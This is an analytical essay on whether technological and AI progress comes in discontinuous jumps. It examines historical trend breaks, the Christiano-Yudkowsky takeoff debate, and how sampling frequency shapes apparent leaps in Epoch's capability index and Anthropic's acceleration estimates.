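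The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any previous ship. If the trend in earlier ships is modelled as a hyperbola, the discontinuity shrinks from around 400 years of progress to 11 or 13. The discontinuity could hardly have been larger on this model, because the curve predicted ships of unlimited size a decade or so later. Grace estimates that, on many measures, nobody actually built a larger ship for forty years. Because the hyperbola forecast later ships so badly, its good fit to earlier ones is weak evidence that the Great Eastern was on trend.

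The same ambiguity affects economic history. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that world output over the last 10,000 years fits a single hyperbola, yet the Industrial Revolution seems sudden on a scale of millennia.

Missing data can also create apparent jumps. AI Impacts estimates that Eli Whitney's 1793 cotton gin, a machine for removing seeds from cotton, was 10 to 25 years early in the weight of cotton one person could clean in a day. Two obscure gins from 1747 and 1788 look more than a thousand years early on the same measure. Grace suspects that AI Impacts may lack records that would show these two gins were part of fast, gradual progress.

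Estimates of book production in western Europe between 600 and 1800 come at intervals of 50 or 100 years. They contain five jumps that put production more than ten years ahead of its previous trend, four of them by more than 100 years. Grace is unimpressed by these jumps, because a noisy series with one point per century will sometimes be a century ahead of its trend. Production had been doubling every 104 years, so an estimate that was twice the true value would make production appear 104 years early.

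She thinks the printing press had a clearer effect on the growth rate, as the doubling time fell from 104 years to 43. But a slope change of this kind can itself show up as a discontinuity. If growth speeds up just after one measurement, with no step at all, the formula gives at the next measurement

d × (old doubling time ÷ new doubling time − 1),

where d is again the interval. For books, that is 1.4 years if the next measurement comes after one year, 71 years after fifty and 142 after a hundred. Rare measurement can therefore turn a change of rate into a large discontinuity.

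Grace counted 15 trends with a relatively sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She infers that a discontinuity may be a warning of more fast progress to come, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Some of the overlap could come from the arithmetic described above.

A change of slope can't explain every case. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducts (conducts electricity without resistance) had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year and later rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. That change alone would put the record about 13 years ahead of the old trend after one year. But the record went from around 30 kelvin in 1986 to more than 90 in 1987, which AI Impacts counts as 140 years ahead of the old trend, so there was a sudden jump as well as a change of slope.

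### Planes, missiles and telegraphs

Several of the ten events happened when a new technology first became able to do a job. Ships held the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, and the fastest liners had been improving gradually for about eighty years. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour. Grace calculates that if it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But no plane could then fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed, and by the time one could, planes were much faster. The first non-stop flight took about 16 hours, at roughly four times the speed of the fastest liner.

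More frequent measurements of Atlantic crossings would not have smoothed this jump, because planes were absent from that record until 1919. Someone who tracked the range and speed of planes could have predicted it. Grace makes the same point about missiles. A ballistic missile flies unpowered for most of its journey, so it must reach a certain speed to travel a given distance. By her simplified calculation, crossing the Atlantic requires about 7,000 knots, while the fastest aircraft in the record at the time flew at 288 knots. Once rockets were improving faster than planes, someone could have predicted a jump from the two trends.

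Crossing a threshold on one measure may mean little on another. The first transatlantic cable took 16 hours to send a 98-word message. That was much faster than a ship, which needed more than a week, but the ship was faster for texts of more than about 1,400 words.

### Image recognition, chess and protein folding

AlexNet, a neural network that won the yearly ImageNet image-labelling contest in 2012, has a reputation as a breakthrough. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* gives the best error rate in the first contest, in 2010, as 28.2%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* reports that every team in 2011 had an error rate of at least 25%, as did every team in 2012 except AlexNet, which had an error rate of 16.4%.

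AI Impacts concluded that AlexNet was not a discontinuity of more than ten years, and Grace describes it as a few years ahead of a very short trend. The past rate of progress comes from a single interval between two yearly contests, so the size of the discontinuity depends almost as much on one earlier result as on AlexNet's. If the best error rate in 2011 had been 25%, progress would have been 3.2 percentage points a year and AlexNet would have been 1.7 years ahead of the trend. If it had been 27%, AlexNet would have been 7.8 years ahead.

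A ten-year threshold is also poorly suited to fast-moving fields. If a quantity doubles every four months, it grows about a billion-fold in ten years. A sudden 64-fold rise in METR's time horizon would astonish AI researchers, but it would equal only two years of progress at that rate. Finding no ten-year discontinuity is therefore much weaker evidence of smooth progress in AI than in shipbuilding.

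Computer chess provides better evidence, because the record is long and regular. AI Impacts took the rating of the best program on the Swedish list at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018 and assumed a linear trend in Elo points. It found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the trend rate. The largest was a four-year jump in 2008. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* dates this jump to 2007 and puts it at a little over five years.

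Part of the jump on the Swedish computer chess list came from the test conditions. The Swedish testers moved some programs to a faster computer at the same time as a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. The average program on the list gained 120 points, and the jump was larger there by roughly the same amount than on lists that kept their old hardware. Jones gives an average gain of 50 points a year for computer chess, which makes 120 points equal to 2.4 years of progress, so the new computer may account for about half of the jump.

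Slate Star Codex describes Go programs as improving fairly gradually until DeepMind's AlphaGo made a large leap. In September 2015, no program was known to have beaten a professional in a fair game. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. AI Impacts did not include Go among its 38 trends.

Progress in predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins is measured less often, at CASP, a contest where researchers compare their methods every two years. DeepMind entered AlphaFold in 2018 and AlphaFold 2 in 2020. Eliezer Yudkowsky cites AlphaFold 2 as a shock to experts who had already been shocked by AlphaFold. We can't tell from two official results two years apart whether DeepMind improved its system steadily in between or made most of the gain at once.

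Infrequent measurements leave the past rate of progress in doubt. For example, the top score in a contest held every two years might rise by 2 points each time, then by 20 when a new laboratory enters, and by 30 at the next contest. That last gain came 28 years early at the old pace of 1 point a year, but only one year early at the 10 points a year of the interval before it. Both calculations are correct, and which one to use depends on whether the laboratory's arrival started a new trend or was a single jump.

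### What Christiano and Yudkowsky conclude

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two researchers who study the risks of advanced AI, draw opposite lessons from such cases. Christiano reasons that if many people are trying to build something valuable, someone will usually succeed with a slightly worse version first. He therefore expects someone to build very powerful AI before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI, and forecasts that world output will double over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* lists chess programs, computers, ships and world output among his preferred examples, and adds that he still gives a fast transition about a one-in-three chance.

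Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued over whether small technical improvements have small effects. Yudkowsky grants that every invention has forerunners and that something about it always changes continuously. For example, the first nuclear reactor could almost sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did. But he points out that the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not just slower versions of their successful aeroplane. He also argues that AlphaGo added few new ideas to earlier AI and still broke the trend in Go.

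Yudkowsky thinks that AI able to improve itself could cross a threshold like the one in a nuclear reactor. Each generation of neutrons in a chain reaction is a fixed multiple of the one before. Starting from 1,000 neutrons, a multiple of 0.999 leaves practically none after 10,000 generations, while a multiple 0.2% higher, 1.001, produces 22 million.

Crossing that line is a slope change in the terms used here. The number of neutrons does not jump then, and an engineer who measures the multiple can see the line approaching. Christiano replies similarly that AI will be mediocre at improving AI before it is great at it, and that its contribution will overtake that of human researchers when it is about as fast as theirs. He expects the rate of progress to change fairly rapidly at that point, but thinks people could forecast the change from the two trends, as with planes and ships.

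Christiano attributes AlphaGo's jump to a large company spending far more on Go than the individual programmers who had worked on it before. He argues that neglected problems leave room for big gains, but expects companies to invest so much in general AI that few easy gains will remain. Yudkowsky answers that heavy investment in a field doesn't guarantee heavy investment in the particular idea that turns out to matter. His main counterexample is humans, whose brains differ little from those of chimpanzees but who have had vastly more effect on the world. Christiano responds that evolution was not selecting for technology, whereas AI developers are trying to make their systems useful.

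AI Impacts' data give Christiano some support on this last point. The group separated product features, such as the size of a ship, from product performance, which covers measures close to a product's main purpose. The 16 feature trends averaged 4.6 discontinuities each. The six performance trends averaged 0.3 each and had no large ones, though this count appears to leave out the two doubtful cotton gins. Six trends is a small sample, but the pattern fits the idea that people who work directly on a goal tend to approach it gradually.

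The same data can't settle the question of first successes, because AI Impacts does not count a rise from zero as a discontinuity. It excludes these rises because every new kind of object produces one. This leaves out the Wright brothers' first powered flight and the first working reactor when each is measured on its own scale, and these are the kind of case Yudkowsky has in mind. AI Impacts responds that an important invention should also cause a jump in some broader measure that people were already improving. Nuclear weapons caused a jump in energy per weight, but not clearly in the cost of an explosion.

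In *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, the disagreement is about whether progress will come from existing systems that keep improving or from new ones that improve much faster. Grace replied that by "discontinuity" she usually means one system doing much better than the previous one, not a sudden change during the training of a single system.

The sampling explanation fits parts of both Yudkowsky's and Christiano's positions. Astral Codex Ten illustrates Yudkowsky's view with an imaginary AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society, although the rate of progress is the same throughout. Christiano expected the usefulness of Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, to rise smoothly, with "step sizes determined by arbitrary decisions about when to release something."

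Both men found it hard to turn the dispute into a test. Christiano predicted that revenue from Codex would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised by either five years of stagnation or a massive leap within two years. Christiano objected that someone who makes such loose predictions shouldn't claim later events as proof that he was right. Individual cases prove little, because each side can keep naming inventions that suit it.

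### Records beaten by a small margin

Progress on benchmarks may also look smoother than the research behind it. *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* gives the example of batch normalisation, a method that keeps the signals inside a neural network on a steady scale during training. It was a relatively large advance, and later models would perform much worse without it. Yet the paper that introduced it lowered the record error rate on ImageNet only from 4.94% to 4.82%. The suggested reason is that researchers needed a new record to publish, so they stopped improving their system once they had one.

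If this is right, a big advance appears in the record as a series of small gains, because the first paper reports only a narrow lead and later papers report the rest. Closely spaced records would then hide a jump in the underlying methods. This is a reason to be careful about inferring smooth progress from academic benchmarks, though the same incentive might not apply once companies are investing enormous sums.

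This argument is weaker over longer periods. If other researchers achieve the remaining gains within a year, a yearly record will still show most of the jump. AlexNet's lead of at least 8.6 percentage points shows that researchers don't always stop at a narrow win. The original post also makes an exception for residual networks, a later design that beat the record by a wide margin.

Commenters on the post disagreed about what it implies for general AI. One accepted that the incentive adds points to the curve but saw no reason it would prevent a jump, so the smooth record would be weak evidence about the final steps. Another expected the same incentive to operate until general AI arrives, with many people fighting for tiny improvements in a technology that is already fairly mature. A third suggested that the first few key innovations in any technology tend to be abrupt, as with the first planes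 that could fly more than a few kilometres. On that view, the forecast depends on whether general AI will be a late improvement to today's systems or the first product of a new idea.

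## AI benchmark records at different sampling intervals

The record of leading AI models covers only a few years, but it contains enough models to test the sampling explanation. One can delete most of the record-setting models from the full list and see how large the steps between the remaining ones look. The Epoch Capabilities Index suits this test because it covers models from 2023 to 2026 on one scale.

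Many people follow OpenAI's progress by version number. Epoch AI scores GPT-4 (released in March 2023) at 126.2 on the index, GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.0, and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) at 167. Someone who tried only these three models would have seen two leaps, of 23.8 and 17 points. The time horizon doubles with roughly every five points, so the tasks the models could complete became about 27 times as long in the first leap and 11 times as long in the second.

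The gain from GPT-5 to Astra was smaller than the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but it took 13 months rather than 29. Average progress therefore rose from 9.9 to 15.8 points a year.

### Nineteen record holders

The next table adds back the models in between. Anthropic makes the Claude models, Google makes Gemini, and the rest are OpenAI's. The scores come from Epoch's data as of 1 September 2026, except for Astra's, which Epoch added later.

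| Release | Model | ECI | Gain over the last record | Days since the last record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | – | – |
| 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 | 0.3 | 352 |
| 9 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.6 | 1.1 | 40 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.8 | 1.2 | 34 |
| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 1.2 | 38 |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 6.6 | 84 |
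| 17 December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 6.0 | 96 |
| 31 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 2.0 | 104 |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | 2.4 | 16 |
| 10 June 2025 | o3-pro | 147.5 | 0.5 | 55 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 2.5 | 58 |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 0.3 | 61 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 2.8 | 42 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 2.0 | 23 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 1.2 | 56 |
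| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 2.3 | 28 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 3.2 | 49 |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0.8 | 47 |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 167 | 4.5 | 86 |

When the intermediate models are included, the two leaps become 18 steps with a median size of 2.0 points. GPT-5 was 23.8 points above GPT-4 but only 2.5 above o3-pro, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Most of the difference between those two gaps comes from leaving out the models between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

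The steps to o1-mini and o1 are still large. Together they account for 31% of the rise from GPT-4 to Astra, in 14% of the time. Of all the steps up to Claude Fable 5, they are also the only ones where Epoch's 90% ranges for the old and new record holders don't overlap. For the other 15, the index doesn't give much confidence that the new leader was better. The overlap somewhat exaggerates this doubt, though, because the same benchmarks feed into both scores.

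Scores change between editions of the index because Epoch estimates all models and tests together, so adding a test can change an old model's score. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that seven newly added benchmarks feed into the index. An earlier edition had GPT-4 at 125.8 instead of 126.2, which hardly matters over 29 months. It also had o3-pro at 148.75 instead of 147.51, which would cut GPT-5's step from 2.5 points to about 1.3. Closely spaced records therefore show the general path more reliably than the size of any single step.

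### The arrival of reasoning models

OpenAI released o1-mini together with o1-preview, which scored 135.8. These were the first reasoning models, and they can be compared with the pace of the previous 15 months. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the record rose 3.8 points in 464 days, or 3.0 points a year. At that pace, o1-preview's gain of 5.8 points was worth 1.9 years of progress, and it came after only 84 days, or 0.23 years. By the formula that AI Impacts uses for discontinuities, the model arrived

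5.8 ÷ 3.0 − 0.23 = 1.7 years early.

The estimate of the earlier pace is the weak part of this calculation. GPT-4 held the record for almost a year, and then four models in a row each set a new record between February and June 2024. From the first of those four to the last, the record rose at a rate of 11.4 points a year. Using that rate as the trend would make o1-preview only about three months early.

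Epoch's own trend line for non-reasoning models rises by about 6 points a year and stands at 132.6 on the day o1-preview was released. It reaches o1-preview's score six months later. The score is also within the range, with an upper limit of about 137.7, where Epoch's method would expect the next record to fall 90% of the time. But the line includes non-reasoning models released as late as February 2025, so nobody could have drawn it when o1-preview came out in September 2024.

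The full o1 model, released three months later, is harder to fit into the old trend. It scored 142.7 when the non-reasoning trend line was at 134.3 and the top of its range was at 139.2, which put it more than a year ahead of the line. The earlier release alone was weak evidence of a break in the trend, but the two releases together are strong evidence.

How the rise divides between the two releases is uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Anson Ho and colleagues, lists scores in different units. Converted to today's scale, those scores put o1-mini 8.3 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 another 2.9 points above o1-mini. In the September 2026 edition, the gains are 6.6 and 6.0 points. The total gain is similar, at 11.2 points in the paper and 12.7 in the September 2026 edition, so a rapid rise in late 2024 is much better supported than its exact shape.

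Epoch fits a second line to the 13 records from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. It rises by 14 points a year, a little over twice as fast as the first. On 12 September 2024, the second line is 4.7 points above the first, a step equal to about nine months of progress at the old pace. After seven months, the steeper slope had added as much as the step, and by June 2026 it accounted for about three quarters of the 18-point gap between the lines. This assumes that non-reasoning models would have kept to the first line, which nobody can check because Epoch counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model.

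Since then the record has been remarkably regular. None of the 13 models is more than 2.2 points from the second line, or about two months of progress. Astra provides a better test, because Epoch downloaded the data for its line two days before the release. The line predicted 165.3, with a 90% range of 162.0 to 170.8, and Astra's 167 is about six weeks ahead of it. Outside estimates also put Claude Mythos Preview on the faster trend, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

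The sampling explanation therefore works well for the leap from GPT-5 to Astra. At 14 points a year, the gain should have been about 15 points, and it was 17. The explanation works less well for the leap from GPT-4 to GPT-5, because the trend really changed during that interval. An observer who saw only the two end points could not have known about the change.

### Looking once a year

The record can be sampled by version number or at fixed dates, as in an annual review. The table shows the best public model on 14 March, the anniversary of GPT-4's release, and on 14 September.

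| Date | Best model | ECI | Gain in six months | Gain in twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | – | – |
| September 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 0 | – |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 10.1 | 10.5 |
| March 2025 | o1 | 142.7 | 6.0 | 16.2 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 7.3 | 13.4 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 8.6 | 15.9 |
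| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 167 | 8.5 | 17.0 |

Yearly measurements of the same thing can show different patterns depending on the month they are taken. Measured every March, the yearly gains were 0.3, 16.2 and 15.9 points, which an observer would probably describe as a standstill followed by a sudden and lasting change of pace. The gains measured every September were 10.5, 13.4 and 17.0 points, which looks like a gentle acceleration with no break.

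The September result depends on the coincidence that OpenAI released o1-mini two days before the observer looked. If every look is moved to 11 September, the gains become 3.8, 20.0 and 17.0, and the gentle acceleration becomes a jump. An observer who measures this record yearly can't distinguish a step from a change of slope, even though measurement error matters little over such long intervals. Measuring twice a year helps a little, showing one exceptional half-year, in 2024, followed by gains that rise from 6 to about 8.5 points.

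### Why GPT-5 disappointed people

If infrequent looks make steady progress seem sudden, frequent looks should make it seem dull. GPT-5's reception fits this prediction.

In Epoch AI's comparison, GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times as long as GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times as long as GPT-4's. Epoch judged both increases consistent with the longer-term trend. The second increase was smaller, but it also took less time. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* puts the gaps between releases at 34 and 29 months. A 36-fold increase is 5.2 doublings and a 25-fold increase is 4.6, so the time horizon doubled about every 6.6 months over the first gap and every 6.2 months over the second.

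Yet New Scientist wrote that GPT-5's modest gains suggested progress was slowing, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall. Obsolete argues that such articles compared unlike things. Reviewers compared GPT-5 with rival models only a few months old, whereas they had compared GPT-4 with much older technology.

Epoch's index shows roughly how large this effect is. The earliest version of GPT-3.5 in its table, from June 2023, scores 113.0, 13 points below GPT-4. GPT-5's lead over o3-pro was a fifth as large. Users who went straight from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would have seen a 24-point gain, but most people who wrote about GPT-5 had tried other models in the meantime.

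The earlier upgrade, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, was also unusually dramatic because the two models reached ChatGPT users in quick succession. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on GPT-3.5 in late 2022, when the technology behind it was nearly a year old, according to Obsolete. GPT-4 followed a few months later. METR's estimates, as quoted by Obsolete, rose about eightfold, from 36 seconds for GPT-3.5 to five minutes for GPT-4, but part of that progress had happened before ChatGPT came out. Progress can look faster than it was when models are released closer together than their underlying technology was developed.

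After GPT-4, developers began releasing models almost as soon as they had trained them. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the leader on Epoch's index then changed 17 times, with each model staying on top for a median of about seven weeks. Ethan Mollick's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, published in One Useful Thing, counts 20 different leaders since early 2024 and 180 models that are now better than GPT-4 was at its release.

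Saturated tests added to the impression of a slowdown. When Obsolete asked the New Scientist writer which benchmarks he had in mind, he named MMLU and HumanEval. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the score rose from 44% with GPT-3 to 86% with GPT-4, and GPT-5 added only a few points. On HumanEval, a programming test, the three models scored 0%, 67% and 93.4%. GPT-5 could not have repeated GPT-4's 67-point gain because only 33 points were left, but it cut the failure rate to a fifth of GPT-4's. On SWE-bench Verified, a harder programming test with more room for improvement, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 65%.

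Epoch's comparison can't fully avoid this problem. Epoch used the tests that were prominent in each period, and these were mostly different because GPT-4's successors scored close to the maximum on the tests where GPT-3 could score at all. For three tests, Epoch also had to use later updates of GPT-4 instead of the original, so the measured gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5 are probably too small.

Some of the disappointment with GPT-5 had nothing to do with sampling. Obsolete attributes it to technical faults at the launch, OpenAI's abrupt withdrawal of its older models, and exaggerated claims by its chief executive, Sam Altman. In Interconnects, Lambert adds that OpenAI also needed the model to be cheap enough for ChatGPT's huge audience, so raw ability was only one of its aims. GPT-3 could also barely follow instructions while its successors could, a qualitative change that can happen only once.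 GPT-5's biggest gains were in mathematics and programming, where most users would not notice them.

So the reaction to GPT-5 is weak evidence about the pace of AI progress, and only moderately good evidence that release frequency affects how people perceive that pace, because too many other things had changed since GPT-4.

### Epoch's test for an acceleration

The table shows the step and the change of slope in late 2024, but such patterns can arise by chance. Epoch AI ran a more formal test in April 2026, comparing eight curves on four measures: the capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index that Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

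Epoch prepared each dataset in four ways because the choice of data points can affect the result. The first version contained only models that set a record on release. The second contained the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The third gave the best score available on each day, so it stayed level between records and rose abruptly at each one. The fourth also used daily values but joined successive records with straight lines.

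The last version deals most directly with sampling, because months with many releases count no more than months with few. For example, it spreads the 6.6 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini evenly over 84 days, at 0.08 points a day. Epoch's main conclusions were the same in all four versions, so the acceleration isn't a by-product of more frequent releases.

The next table lists the eight curves Epoch fitted to each version. In the formulas, y is the measure, t is the time in years since the first observation, and the other letters are fitted constants.

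| Curve | Formula | Kind of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | One line for each type of model | A step, a change of slope, or both |
| Bent line | A line with at most one bend | Constant pace, or one change of pace |
| Log-augmented | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Very slow acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
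| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Pace that grows by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Pace that becomes infinite at time t₀ |

Since the time horizon is already on a logarithmic scale here, the exponential curve means that its doubling time keeps shrinking.

A curve with more constants nearly always fits past data better, even if the extra bends only follow noise. Epoch therefore judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the earliest part of the data, measured its errors on later results, then added one more observation and repeated. For the capabilities index, the first fits used data up to June 2024. Epoch measured the errors for the next result and for all results within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It had chosen six months as the main test in advance, so it could not later pick a period that favoured a particular curve.

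It also checked how easily the winning curve could change by removing single observations, or a tenth of the days at a time from the daily data, and recalculating the errors. A rival curve remained a candidate if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials.

The reasoning split, with its step up and steeper slope, predicted best on the first three measures, but a single line predicted best on WeirdML. WeirdML allows few attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in recent training, so the acceleration could have been limited to the kinds of work they targeted. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of results from before the reasoning models, which might be too short a period to reveal a change.

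The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields, so developers can train models by rewarding correct answers. Progress may not have sped up as much in work that is harder to check. The three measures also overlap in subject matter, so their results are weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

No curve was clearly the best fit. Quadratic and exponential curves came close to the reasoning split, but they imply that the pace is still rising, while the split implies that it changed once and has been constant since. Epoch's test gives good grounds for rejecting a single line since 2023 on those three measures, but much weaker grounds for choosing a replacement.

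The test also does not show that reasoning itself caused the change. Over the same few months, developers began using more computing power while models answered questions, relied more on reinforcement learning, and trained models to write out their steps. Epoch uses "reasoning" as a label for all three changes. The winning curve describes what happened well, but a forecaster in June 2024 could not have used it to predict the change, because there were no reasoning models yet to fit its second line to.

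### A break that seems to come too early

In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the change differently, to April 2024. It found that the index had risen by about 8 points a year until then and about 15 a year afterwards. Ho and colleagues also date the change to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model was released.

The shape of the fitted curve may explain part of this. A bent line whose two halves must meet can't contain a step, so it has to steepen before the reasoning models appear in order to reach their higher level. Epoch's two lines from September 2026 are 4.7 points apart on the day of o1-preview's release, and the second is steeper by about 7.8 points a year, so they cross 0.6 years earlier, in February 2024. A bent line would therefore bend near that date even if nothing had changed until September 2024.

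However, the table of records shows faster progress in the spring of 2024, when models without reasoning set four records in four months, so the early date may be partly real. The data include few models from before 2024, and Epoch warns that its scores for models before 2023 are highly uncertain, so we can't distinguish a step in September from a gradual change that began in spring. METR's time horizon doesn't resolve this, since Epoch found a 40% acceleration in it with a break in October 2024.

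### How soon an acceleration would show

Ho and colleagues also used a simulation to test how quickly their method would detect a future acceleration. In the simulation, capabilities rose at a constant rate until a chosen date in 2027 and then twice as fast, while new benchmarks became harder at a constant rate. They generated test scores with random noise from these trends, estimated capabilities from the scores alone, and fitted a line with one break to the estimates for the leading models. They counted the acceleration as detected if the slope after the break exceeded the slope before it by a set factor.

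With moderate noise and all models accelerating, detecting the acceleration took two to three months. Noise had the largest effect, and raising it from half to four times the normal level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. The number of models that accelerated had a smaller effect. Detection was 27% faster when all of them did than when only a quarter did. An eightfold acceleration was not much easier to detect than a twofold one.

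Two to three months is also plausible for the real index. If the pace doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, the record would be 3.5 points above the old trend after three months, whereas records since September 2024 have typically been about one point away from it. But a new record comes only about every seven weeks, so the alarm would be based on only one or two models.

The method's main weakness is false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress with no acceleration, the method detected one in 38% of cases on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If one period in five had a real acceleration and the method never missed one, then in 100 periods it would detect 20 real accelerations and about 30 false ones, so only about 40% of its detections would be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag cases for further investigation,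 together with other evidence.

On the real data up to late 2025, the method found that progress had become 1.95 times as fast after the April 2024 break. The threshold for a detection was 2, so the biggest known change in the record narrowly failed to count. The paper also tested a forecast made at the start of September 2024, deliberately chosen as the worst moment because it was just before the first reasoning models, and described it as only slightly too low for the following year. This is consistent with the size of the break, since a doubled slope makes a large difference over several years but produces only a modest error in the first, which is easy to mistake for a run of good models.

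### New estimates since October 2026

Epoch's records since September 2024 follow a straight line, which makes another large acceleration in public models up to the summer of 2026 unlikely. However, METR's investigation at Anthropic found a 1.9-fold speed-up on the company's own index since October 2025.

The estimate has risen as more models entered the calculation. In September 2026, Anthropic's technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, as Mowshowitz notes. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the equivalent document for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and that METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Including unreleased models shortens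 the sampling interval where the public record has no data. The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty in METR's estimate.

Epoch's public scores allow a rough comparison for Anthropic alone. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, the company's models gained 20.4 points, or 12.9 a year. From Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, they gained 15.6 points, or 22.4 a year, which is 1.7 times as fast. The calculation uses only three models, and the uncertainty in Fable 5's score alone means the ratio could be anywhere from 1.4 to 2.1.

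Over the same two periods, the best score from any company's model rose by 14.8 and then by 18.0 points a year, a ratio of only 1.2. Anthropic held the record at the start, was three points behind GPT-5 in September 2025, and led again by June 2026. Much of the acceleration in its public models therefore came from falling behind and catching up. The same effect could explain part of METR's estimate, and METR warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low. But METR used different tests and later models, so Epoch's scores can't show how large the effect is.

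METR is confident that Anthropic's speedup did not come from faster growth in its computing power. It attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

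METR also cautions that Anthropic's index covers tasks whose results are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Naam takes this objection further, pointing to OpenAI's data on its own research work. There, the length of task that AI completes with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extension of METR's trend would predict. If he is right, the steady trend on Epoch's index and the faster one at Anthropic both describe progress on well-specified tasks, while progress on the work of a research laboratory is slower and outsiders have only begun to measure it.

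## A disputed jump: Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software that the company withheld it from the public and gave it only to selected partners, who could use it to repair their own systems. The model's technical report, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), describes "a striking leap" in test scores over Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model.

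Infrequent measurement can't explain that leap, because Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 only 61 days earlier. At the company's usual pace, its best score on its own capability index would have risen by a little over 2 points in that time. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that expected level. The dispute is over what kind of break this was, and whether it was a break for AI in general or only for Anthropic.

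### The slope-ratio test

The AECI is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few benchmarks and models appear in both Epoch's data and Anthropic's, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

To test whether progress has accelerated, Anthropic takes the best setting of each of its models and keeps only the models that set a new company record. It then chooses one of these as a breakpoint, fits one straight line up to that model and another after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 means the pace has not changed. Anthropic repeats the test with the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview.

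The rate of progress after the breakpoint was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the rate before it. The rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the breakpoint at Opus 4.6.

Much of this spread comes from the arithmetic. Suppose that progress never sped up and Mythos Preview was simply a one-off step of h points above an old trend of b points a year. If the breakpoint lies D years before the new model, with no other model in between, the second line has to climb the whole step in that time, and the ratio is

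1 + h / (b × D).

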